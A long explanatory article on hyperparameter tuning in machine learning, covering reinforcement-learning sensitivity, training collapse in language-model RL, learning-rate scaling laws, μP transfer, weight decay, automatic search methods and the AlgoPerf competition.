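In 92% of the algorithm–dataset pairs, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds, and this held for 83% after the researchers removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running extra seeds is therefore a poor substitute for a proper search over settings, though it is needed to show how reliable the chosen settings are. On the control tasks, most of the gain from searching came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took more trials to stabilize.

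Usually one to three settings mattered most. The researchers measured how strongly each setting's value correlated with the score, then calculated each setting's share of the total. For ReBRAC, one of the methods, the top three settings had a median share of 85.8%. If all nine settings had been equally important, three would have had 33.3%. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On the control tasks, the most important setting for BCQ was the discount factor, for another method the number of neurons, and for ReBRAC the strength of a penalty.

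The most important setting also changed between datasets for the same algorithm. For ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, it was usually the learning rate, but on a kitchen task and several others the length of those sequences mattered more. An engineer who knows that only two or three settings will matter still has to find out which ones. The measure also treats each setting separately, so it misses interactions like the one between batch size and learning rate.

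Searches for good settings on past tasks can still help with a new one. For each of six algorithms, researchers took the best 10% of runs on other tasks and used the median value of each setting as the default. They tested these defaults on 25 tasks not used to choose them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the recorded behaviour scores 1, the average of the middle half of results rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning on each task gave 0.93, so the new defaults achieved about half the gain from full tuning without any search on the new task.

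### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

DreamerV3, the system by Hafner and colleagues whose initial weights were discussed earlier, is the strongest evidence that careful design can replace much of this tuning. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 used one fixed set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks, including Atari, simulated robots and Minecraft, and generally beat methods that experts had tuned for particular kinds of task. DreamerV3 learns to predict the results of its actions and trains its policy on those predictions.

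Much of its design deals with scale. Rewards of 1 in one game and 1,000 in another produce errors and gradients of very different sizes, so a learning rate that suits the first may be far too high for the second. DreamerV3 compresses large inputs with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, keeps the sign, and hardly changes numbers near zero.

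The network predicts rewards and values by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of numbers, spaced more widely as they get larger, instead of predicting a single number. If two neighbouring entries were 10 and 20, a target of 13 would become a probability of 0.7 on 10 and 0.3 on 20. The gradient then depends on the error in these probabilities, so a target of 13,000 does not change the weights any more than a target of 13 does.

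DreamerV3 also encourages exploration by giving the policy a small fixed bonus for randomness. This bonus would be negligible next to returns in the thousands and overwhelming next to returns of 0.001. (A return is the total reward from some point on.) To make the same bonus work across tasks, the system divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if the gap is greater than 1. In a task where reward is rare, dividing by a smaller gap would magnify tiny random differences before the policy had found anything worth learning.

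DreamerV3 still required some work from experts. Hafner and colleagues used smaller networks for robot control than for most other tasks, and they varied how often the system reused old experience. In Minecraft, where the goal was to mine a diamond, they gave a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way and made blocks break faster than in the ordinary game. Like DeepMind's 2015 Atari system, DreamerV3 learned each task from scratch, so it was still narrow.

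Someone has to define the problem by deciding what the system observes, which actions it can take and what earns a reward, and no default setting can replace those decisions. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They judged that 17 had modelled the security problem incorrectly and 6 more had made minor errors. Such errors are hard to spot because the system can still earn high rewards. For example, a network-defence policy trained with a badly chosen reward might score well by locking every account.

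### Why training collapses in language models

In 2018, Irpan thought one plausible future for reinforcement learning was to be used only as a fine-tuning step. Developers of language models now use it this way. A pretrained model already gets some answers right, so it earns rewards much more often than a random policy would.

In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and 4 of 16 answers are right. The average is −0.5, so each right answer is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Because GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, it doesn't need a separate value estimate. But if all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average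 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

These runs can still collapse, and one hard-to-see cause is a difference in rounding between two programs. For speed, developers generate answers with one program and update the weights with another. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round along the way, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote it. This ratio corrects for changes to the weights since then, but the rounding differences distort it.

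*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this cause using a generating program built to match the training program's probabilities exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems with this program and with a standard one. With the standard program, the training reward reached 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on a maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched program, the reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. However, matching the probabilities exactly rules out some of the shortcuts that make generation fast.

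In a smaller model, the standard program made 17.3% of token probabilities move in the wrong direction during the first ten steps, while the matched program made none do so. The measured distance between the old and new policies, a usual warning sign, was also unreliable. In one version of the training, it stayed close to normal while the reward was already falling.

Researchers disagree about the best remedy. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who blamed a common 16-bit number format and greatly reduced the mismatch by using a more precise one in both programs. According to *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026), differences in low-level code and in how the work is split across chips matter just as much. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the collapse as an optimisation problem and lowers the learning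 rate when answers suddenly get longer, which stabilised training at several model sizes. These results are compatible, since rounding can start the instability and the learning rate can affect how severe it becomes.

### Which settings matter for language models

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. It found that the limit on answer length was another common source of instability. When the limit cut off 10–15% of answers, training typically got worse and did not recover unless somebody intervened. The paper's final recipe, ScaleRL, kept the share of cut-off answers below 5% for most of the run. It ends long reasoning by inserting a phrase to signal that time is up, so that the model still gives an answer.

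Another sensitive setting is the cap on the probability ratio, which limits how much one token can affect an update. In DAPO, a widely used method, changing the upper cap altered the best score the model could reach as well as how fast it improved. Another method, CISPO, performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. A third, GSPO, was also insensitive once the cap was roughly right, but it was still unstable, and several of its runs diverged midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger one.

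To compare recipes, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here C is the computation used so far, M is the amount at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the standard ScaleRL run, M was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. By this formula, the model has made 79% of its eventual gain at twice M and 93% at four times M.

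| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so an engineer who judged them by a short trial would have rejected both. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing the mismatch between the two programs. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, mostly affected speed.

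In the finished recipe, though, undoing any one choice hardly changed the ceiling. Even the 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger one. How much a setting matters depends on the rest of the recipe, so it is risky to copy a single setting from someone else's recipe.

### Can a short run predict a long one?

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the score levelled off near 0.65. Fitting the kind of curve usually used for pretraining to the same data had given a prediction of 1.0, a perfect score. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. These forecasts work only for stable recipes, and they predict the later part of a run from its early part, not a large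 model's results from a small one's.

The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a harder test in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores on several subjects, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The curves forecast the later scores well for maths, which the model had trained on, but less reliably for coding and planning.

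Over the first 200 steps, the S-shaped curve was often almost indistinguishable from one that keeps rising steadily each time computation doubles. After that, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the steadily rising curve, while the same model trained on maths and code levelled off, a difference that was not apparent in the early scores.

The starting model mattered too. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse.

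## Can a large model's settings be worked out from small models?

Kakao, a South Korean internet company, trained a language model with 155 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Comparing five learning rates at full size would have taken five such runs. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team instead predicted a learning rate of 0.000385 from five runs of a smaller model. The final run used about 98 times as much computation as the five smaller runs combined. Developers of the largest models usually have to work this way, because they can afford only one full training run.

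Engineers make such predictions in two ways. They can find the best settings at several small sizes, fit a formula to them and extend it to the large size. Or they can change how the initial weights and learning rates depend on the size of the network, so that the same settings are best for small and large models and can be copied from one to the other. Kakao's team combined the two methods.

### Fitting a formula to small runs

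Suppose an engineer trains a small model several times with different learning rates and plots the final loss against the logarithm of the learning rate. Near the best value the points lie roughly on a parabola, and its lowest point is an estimate of the best learning rate, even if no run used exactly that value. The engineer repeats this for several model sizes and amounts of data. On logarithmic scales the lowest points often lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

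best learning rate = k × N^−a × D^−b.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and k, a and b come from the fit.

DeepSeek used the total computation, C, in place of N and D for one of its early models. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formulas:

batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

learning rate = 0.3118 × C^−0.1250

In DeepSeek's formulas, the best batch size becomes about 2.1 times as large and the best learning rate falls by 25% with each tenfold increase in computation. DeepSeek's experiments used budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. At 10²⁴ operations, more than 3,000 times the largest budget tested, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.00031.

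Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a law for setting the learning rate to results from mixture-of-experts models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters, trying seven learning rates. To save computation, they trained each model on about 120 billion tokens and extrapolated its loss curve to 500 billion. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports another law, with quite different exponents.

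| Law | Change in best learning rate when the model doubles | Change when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 14% lower | 22% lower |
| OpenEuroLLM | 31% lower | 16% lower |

For a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, one law divides the learning rate by 3.7 and the other by 6.2. Each group fitted its law to its own models and data, so both may be right for those conditions, but using either law's exponents elsewhere would be risky. Continued training of an existing model also seems to need its own fit. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) describes a separate search for that case, in which the best learning rate again fell and the best batch size rose as computation increased.

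Some of the disagreement may be harmless. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows that many rules are nearly optimal when engineers adjust the learning rate, the batch size and momentum (how long the optimiser averages past gradients) together. Under some batch-size rules, the best learning rate even rises with more data.

### Making one setting fit every width

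The other approach depends on how fast a sum of *n* numbers grows. If the numbers are random, with an average of zero and a typical size of 1, positive and negative ones partly cancel and the sum has a typical size of √n. An engineer who has to multiply this sum by a constant *c*, and finds the best *c* by trial, will get a different answer for every *n*. But if the engineer writes *c* as α/√n and tunes α, the best α hardly changes once *n* is large, so a value found with 256 numbers also works for 8,192. If the numbers all have the same sign, nothing cancels, so the sum grows in proportion to *n* and the right form is α/n.

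Both cases occur in a neural network. A neuron's initial weights are random and unrelated to its inputs, so its sum grows with √n, which is the reason for the 1/√n rule for initial weights. But in a training step, the gradient for each weight is the neuron's error signal times that weight's input, so the direction each weight moves depends on the sign of its input. If the same inputs appear again, all these changes push the neuron's sum the same way, and their total effect grows with *n*.

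Adam and AdamW move every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With 256 inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step can change a neuron's weighted sum by up to 2.56. With 8,192 inputs, it can change the sum by up to about 82. Dividing the learning rate by 32 (8,192/256) brings the maximum change back to 2.56, so a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.01 tuned at width 256 becomes about 0.0003 at width 8,192.

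Maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this reasoning to every layer, so that each step changes the activations by a similar amount at any width. These are its rules for Adam:

| Weights | Typical initial size | Learning rate | A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes, at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the embedding, in a language model) | Same at every width | Same at every width | 0.01 |
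| Hidden | Proportional to 1/√n | Proportional to 1/n | 0.0003 |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n | 0.0003 |

The embedding is a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary token. The network looks up a row instead of adding *n* products, so the embedding's learning rate does not need dividing. The output weights start smaller than the usual 1/√n because training soon makes changes in the hidden activations correlate with these weights, so those changes add up too.

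μP also alters the attention layers, which judge how relevant one token is to another by multiplying two lists of *d* numbers and adding the products. Standard networks divide the total by √d, as if the lists were unrelated. Training makes them related, so μP divides by *d*.

### Tests of μP

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of tuning a small μP model and copying its settings to a large one. In simple image classifiers trained under standard rules, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192. In a translation test, settings copied from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under standard rules but worked well under μP.

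The largest test used the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers searched for settings on a model with 40 million parameters, and the whole search took 7% as much computation as pretraining the large model. With the settings they found, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Its test scores were comparable to those of a GPT-3 model twice its size.

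The comparison had two flaws. The researchers found afterwards that the new run had used a different type of attention by mistake. They also trained the μP model with 32-bit numbers and the comparison run with 16-bit numbers, because numerical problems had made the μP model diverge repeatedly. Part of the improvement may come from these differences. The test still shows that a search using little compute found good settings for a large model, but not that they were the best ones.

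Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, tested this by trying several learning rates at each model size. Under standard rules, the best rate was about 0.016 at width 128, 0.004 at width 512 and 0.001, the lowest value tested, at width 2,048. At the largest width, a rate of 0.016 gave a loss of 7.2 instead of 2.7. Under μP, the best rate stayed the same in most set-ups, and this held in an experiment with models of up to 10 billion parameters.

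However, transfer failed when the normalisation layers had trainable scaling factors, a feature that Chen and colleagues found useful against loss spikes. It also failed with the usual form of weight decay. It seemed to fail with the Lion optimiser too, but the problem disappeared when Lingle averaged over three random seeds.

Several developers have used μP or something similar. Among models with public recipes, *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) cites Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Command A. The evidence is weaker for commercial models. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files suggest xAI used μP for Grok-2. The only reference to μP in OpenAI's GPT-4 report is a citation of a paper that some OpenAI staff helped write.

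### What weight decay does

μP assumes that each update lines up with the layer's inputs. Kosson and colleagues measured this in language models and found that it holds only briefly at the start. Their batches contained about a million tokens, while their layers had at most about 6,000 inputs. Each token's own contribution to an update matches its inputs, but the other tokens' contributions act like noise. Early on, the tokens' gradients are similar and reinforce each other. Later they differ more and the noise dominates, so a wider layer no longer responds more strongly to an update of the same relative size.

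From then on, wide and narrow networks need the same relative update, meaning the size of a step as a fraction of the size of the weights. With AdamW, weight decay controls this fraction. Each step moves a weight by about η, the learning rate, in directions that vary, which adds about η² to the weight's average square. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, which removes about 2ηλ times the average square. If *r* is the weight's typical size, the two effects balance when

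η² = 2ηλr², so r = √(η/(2λ)).

The relative update is then η/r, or √(2ηλ), which depends only on the product of the two settings. The size of the weights is proportional to √(η/λ).

Suppose a small model uses a learning rate of 0.004 and a weight decay of 0.1, and the large model is 16 times as wide. The relative update in the small model settles at about 2.8% per step. μP lowers the large model's learning rate to 0.00025, so if the weight decay stays at 0.1, the relative update settles at only 0.7%. If the engineer raises the weight decay to 1.6, the product of learning rate and weight decay matches the small model's, and the relative update returns to 2.8%. This adjustment, called independent weight decay, therefore cancels μP's reduction of the relative update later in training. It gave much better transfer in Kosson and colleagues' tests on models with up to a billion parameters.

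μP still helps at the beginning. The lower learning rate makes the first updates smaller, before weight decay has had time to shrink the weights, so it works like extra warmup. To test this idea, the researchers removed μP's scaling and lengthened the warmup. A longer linear warmup was not enough. An exponential one transferred the learning rate well, though it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high rates.

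### The embedding layer's learning rate

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, examined the rules of μP individually. In their set-up, μP differed from standard practice in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding layer, the learning rate of the normalisation layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the scaling of attention. They compared all 16 combinations of these choices at widths from 128 to 2,048.

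The embedding's learning rate accounted for most of μP's benefit. The standard version in this study divided every layer's rate by the width, so the embedding learned far too slowly in wide networks. Correcting that one rate made the standard networks about as predictable as μP ones, and slowing the embedding in μP networks brought instability back. The embedding's rate mattered most early in training. Slowing it then in a μP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

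The two explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different layers. Kalra and Barkeshli divided the hidden layers' learning rate by the width in all 16 versions and raised the weight decay to match, so every network they compared already had the adjustment that Kosson and colleagues found important. When Kosson and colleagues applied μP, they left the embedding's learning rate undivided, so they held constant the factor that mattered most in Kalra and Barkeshli's study.

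Both studies found some transfer without weight decay, but they differ on how much transfer depends on it. In Kalra and Barkeshli's most stable networks, settings transferred well without weight decay, and adding it did not fix transfer in the least stable ones. Kosson and colleagues saw partial transfer without it. They explain that the weights then keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, which again makes the relative update similar at every width. Kalra and Barkeshli used only one dataset and one random seed per setting.

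Some newer optimisers, such as Hyperball, avoid the issue by fixing the size of the weights, so the learning rate directly sets how large each update is relative to them. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes one such method. With it, mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 20 layers all used the same transferred learning rate, and the largest was as stable as the smallest.

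### What does not transfer reliably

A small model is useful for tuning only if its best settings are already close to the large model's while it still performs much worse. Longer training is a common difficulty for this kind of transfer. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) describes this as a major challenge, and μP's basic argument does not cover it.

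Fitted power laws do account for training length, but they can become inaccurate at larger scales. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. At the larger scales, the best learning rate was higher than a power law fitted to the smaller results predicted. In one test, they made the prediction with 13% of the computation a full-scale search would need. The predicted rate was too low, and the largest model would have needed 17% more computation with it to reach the same loss as with the best rate.

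Extrapolating the effective learning rate, which is close to the relative update described above, cut this penalty to 1.2%. The researchers' explanation also involves the size of the weights. The weights take a long time to settle when the learning rate is small, and a slightly larger rate helps them settle sooner. With a search budget of 38%, the ordinary method's penalty was also 1.2%.

A μP learning rate tuned on one model may also fail on a much deeper one. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned the rate on a 12-layer image model with the small CIFAR dataset, then used it on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The rate worked about as well as a competing method on three models of similar depth, but a much deeper model learned too little from its training data.

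A change of data did no obvious harm in that case, but fitted laws can depend heavily on the data used to measure the loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports this dependence for an 80-billion-parameter model. The developers' law gave a learning rate of 0.00051. A formula published for another model, Laguna, gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a different learning-rate schedule.

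The right amount of regularisation, which keeps a model from memorising its training data, depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Weight decay can act as regularisation. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (*Mix, Don't Tune*, 2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated up to 100 times. μP's rules scaled the small model's weight decay of 0.1 to 0.4 for a model four times as wide, with 1.43 billion parameters, but the best value was 1.2. When the researchers mixed English text into the training data, the best value was 0.4, as predicted, but the best learning rate was only about a third of the predicted one.

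Choosing the data well helped more than tuning. At the largest model size, adding English data lowered the loss on Arabic by 12.9%, while tuning without English data lowered it by 3.1%. With English data included, tuning lowered the loss by less than another 1%, though it helped more on a test of school science questions.

Engineers have no settled rule for setting weight decay. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compares three published rules for use with μP and the Muon optimiser. For a model twice as wide, trained on the same data, one rule leaves weight decay unchanged and the other two halve it. But experiments suggest that larger models need more weight decay. None of the rules covers repeated passes through the data.

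Results for new architectures are more encouraging. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that combine attention with state-space layers. These layers carry forward a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. μP's theory does not cover them, and the models failed the standard check that μP is working. The best learning rate still stayed the same across widths, and rules designed for state-space layers did worse.

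Most of these runs were short, and the tested rates were about a factor of three apart, so a modest shift in the best rate could have gone unnoticed. The result also depended on which loss the researchers used. On one small dataset, which the models went through about seven times, the best rate was 1.0 by training loss and 0.1 by loss on held-out text. Developers of commercial hybrids have been more cautious. NVIDIA tuned Nemotron-H separately at each size, and Falcon-H1's developers tuned 35 separate multipliers. Seo and colleagues describe those multipliers as a way to improve stability and performance, not as μP-style transfer. Kosson and colleagues, however, count Falcon-H1 among the models that used a variant of μP.

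### Which method to use, and who decides

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted learning rate gave better results than μP at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on a broad English knowledge test with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP. On a Chinese test, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with μP.

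Zhou and colleagues also found almost no benefit from giving the embedding its own learning rate, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli. But Zhou's team started from a rate already fitted to the model's size, and did not divide it by the width. Their models also normalised the numbers that enter the attention calculation. Without this step, the attention scores grew with width, as μP's inventors had warned. Newer designs may therefore have removed part of the problem that μP was meant to solve.

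Kakao's team used each method where it seemed strongest. They used μP to transfer the learning rate from a model with 10.8 billion parameters to one four times as wide, then extrapolated it from about 500 billion training tokens to 10 trillion with a fitted power law. Repeating the search on wider models would have added about 3.7 times the computation of the five small runs.

The engineers still made many decisions themselves. They kept the number of layers fixed because they thought settings did not transfer reliably between models of different depths. They chose the batch size to make efficient use of the chips, since published laws for it conflict. They fitted the power law only to results after 255 billion tokens, because an earlier increase in batch size had disturbed the training. The line fitted these results closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the results all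 came from successive stages of the same five runs.

Small errors in the learning rate often raise the loss only slightly. *Complete-muE* (2026), which extends μP's rules to more kinds of mixture-of-experts model, reports that many of the loss curves are flat around their lowest point. Its researchers therefore aimed for the right range rather than an exact value.

The choice of recipe can matter more. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) reduced weight decay in step with the learning rate during training. A model with about 930 million parameters then reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Apte used identical settings for both versions, so tuning each separately might narrow the gap. A search over learning rates would still not have found this improvement, because someone first had to think of changing the weight decay schedule.

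The few specialists who make these decisions have no practical way to check all of them. Kakao's final run had no loss spikes, and the model compared well with others of similar size, but checking whether 0.000385 was the best learning rate would have required more full-size runs.

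## Can automatic search or better algorithms replace manual tuning?

Most models are far smaller than Kakao's. When a run takes minutes or hours on one machine, a program instead of a person can try the settings.

### Grid search and random search

In grid search, an engineer lists a few values for each setting and the program trains a model with every combination. Trying three values for each of two settings takes nine runs. Trying three values for each of the eight AdamW settings that Wen and colleagues tuned would take 6,561 runs.

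Random search draws a new value for every setting on each trial. Suppose an engineer can run nine trials to tune two settings, the learning rate and the warmup length, and only the learning rate matters. A 3 by 3 grid tests three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine. If the good values fill a tenth of the range, at least one of three evenly spaced values lands among them about a third of the time, and at least one of nine random values does so 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). The engineer doesn't need to know in advance which setting matters.

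*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with grid search on neural networks. Over the same ranges of settings, random search found models that were as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. Omi and colleagues' finding that one to three settings usually matter most helps explain why.

Random points also tend to clump. Criteo AI Lab's *Hyper-parameter optimization algorithms* suggests low-discrepancy sequences, which spread the trials more evenly. At least one of nine evenly spread learning rates would fall in the good tenth of the range about 90% of the time.

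### Searches that use earlier results

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of finished trials, which random search ignores. It fits a statistical model to them that predicts the loss for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A common rule is to try next the settings with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which they should beat the best loss so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero.

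Suppose the best trial so far has a loss of 3.00. Close to that trial, the model predicts 3.00 with a typical error of 0.01. In an untried region, it predicts 3.05 with a typical error of 0.10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvements are 0.004 and 0.020, so the next trial goes to the untried region although its predicted loss is worse.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, puts the best finished trials, say the top fifth, in one group and the rest in another. It then tries settings that are common in the first group and rare in the second. TPE is still in everyday use. For example, *TLRD* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to reason about tables, used 50 TPE trials per dataset to tune each of its tree-based comparison models.

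TPE usually treats each setting separately, which is a weakness when two settings interact, as batch size and learning rate do. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) handles such pairs better. It draws a group of trials from a bell-shaped distribution over the settings, moves its centre towards the best results, and stretches it in the direction where they lie. If large batches work well with high learning rates, the distribution stretches diagonally, so later trials tend to raise or lower the two settings together.

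### Stopping weak trials early

Most bad settings look bad long before a run ends. Successive halving starts many short trials and repeatedly drops the weaker ones. For example, a program might train 81 models for one hour each, then continue the best 27 to a total of three hours each, the best nine to nine hours, the best three to 27 hours and the best one to 81 hours. This takes 297 hours, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 to the end.

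This procedure can drop good settings that start slowly, as longer answers and larger batches did in Khatri and colleagues' runs. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure, starting some rounds with many short trials and others with a few long ones.

Population-based training runs a group of networks in parallel. At intervals, the program replaces the weights and settings of the weakest networks with those of stronger ones, then changes the copied settings slightly. The learning rate can therefore rise or fall during training, and the search finds a schedule for it rather than a single value. The method also favours settings that do well early.

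### What people still have to choose

People still have to decide which settings an automatic search covers and over what range. A search over learning rates that stopped at 0.001 would have missed Wen and colleagues' best value for a small AdamW model. People also have to choose the objective, because the settings that give the lowest training loss may not give the lowest loss on held-out text, as Seo and colleagues found. When a search runs many trials, the best score is partly luck, so engineers need fresh data to measure how good the chosen model is.

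The budget is the hardest limit on automatic search, which often takes dozens of trials. Developers of very large models can afford that many only on smaller versions. Some engineers now have language models propose the next trial, but they still have to run it.

### Searching for the network's design

Neural architecture search also tunes the network's layers and connections. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to train one network to propose designs for another. The resulting network had an error rate of 3.65% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, 0.09 percentage points lower than a similar hand-designed one. A successor, NASNet, used a building block found by searching on that small dataset and stacked copies of it for the much larger ImageNet. It reached 82.7% accuracy and beat the best hand-designed networks with 28% less computation.

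These searches took thousands of GPU-days. Later methods cut this to a few by training one large network that contained all the candidate designs and shared its weights among them. But DARTS, one of the most popular of these methods, tended to pick too many connections that skip a layer, and performance collapsed.

Architecture search produced efficient image networks, but language model developers mostly kept the hand-designed transformer, probably for practical reasons. A search can only combine parts that people have chosen for it. In early comparisons, evolution and reinforcement learning did only slightly better than random search, which suggests that the results depended largely on the choice of parts. Short trials on small networks may also pick a design that does not scale well. Engineers had already adapted chips, software and training recipes to the transformer, so a new design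 would have needed a large advantage to justify switching.

### Optimisers with fewer settings

Another approach is to remove settings from the optimiser. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which means deciding the length of the run in advance. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights instead. Suppose a weight whose best value is 3 keeps bouncing between 2.6 and 3.4 because the learning rate is too high for it to settle. The average of those two values is 3. The optimiser keeps the bouncing weights and their running average, calculates gradients at a point between them, and uses the average as the finished model. This removes the decay schedule, but developers still have to set the learning rate, momentum, weight decay and warmup.

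Learning-rate-free optimisers start from a result about simple bowl-like losses, for which a good constant learning rate is

learning rate = D / (G × √T).

Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G is the size of the gradients and T is the number of steps. With D = 10, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the rate is 0.1. Nobody knows D before training, so methods such as Prodigy start with a tiny guess and raise it as the weights move from their starting point. The losses of deep networks are not bowl-shaped, so the theory's guarantees don't apply to them.

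A learned optimiser replaces the update formula with a small neural network, which takes in each weight's recent gradients and outputs the change to that weight. Its developers train it on many practice tasks, and it may do badly on tasks unlike those. A program can also search for a new formula, which is how Google researchers found the optimiser Lion in 2023. Lion uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient, and it still needs a learning rate.

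### The AlgoPerf competition

The industry group MLCommons runs AlgoPerf, a competition that compares training algorithms by fixing the networks, data and machine and measuring how long each algorithm takes to reach a target score. The first round had eight main tasks, including translation, speech recognition and reconstructing MRI scans, plus altered versions of some of them to catch algorithms that suited only the published tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 teams sent in 18 entries, and that scoring them took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs.

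In one track, entrants supplied a search space. The organisers drew five combinations of settings from it for each task and counted the fastest run. In the self-tuning track, an algorithm had to work with no outside tuning. It could search for settings during the run, but the search counted towards its time. The time limit was three times as long as in the other track.

Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser like Muon and SOAP, won the first track and trained about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned version of AdamW. In the self-tuning track, Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%. AdamG, designed to need no learning rate, reached none of the targets. Schedule-Free AdamW was also about 10% faster than the first track's baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, even though that baseline had five tries at each task. Distributed Shampoo was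 about 24% faster still.

The rules let a self-tuning entry use fixed default settings instead of tuning anything, and people could choose those settings with the published tasks in mind. As Kasimbeg and colleagues point out, the organisers also supplied a target and a time limit, so engineers knew roughly how long to train and what score was possible, which nobody knows for a new problem.

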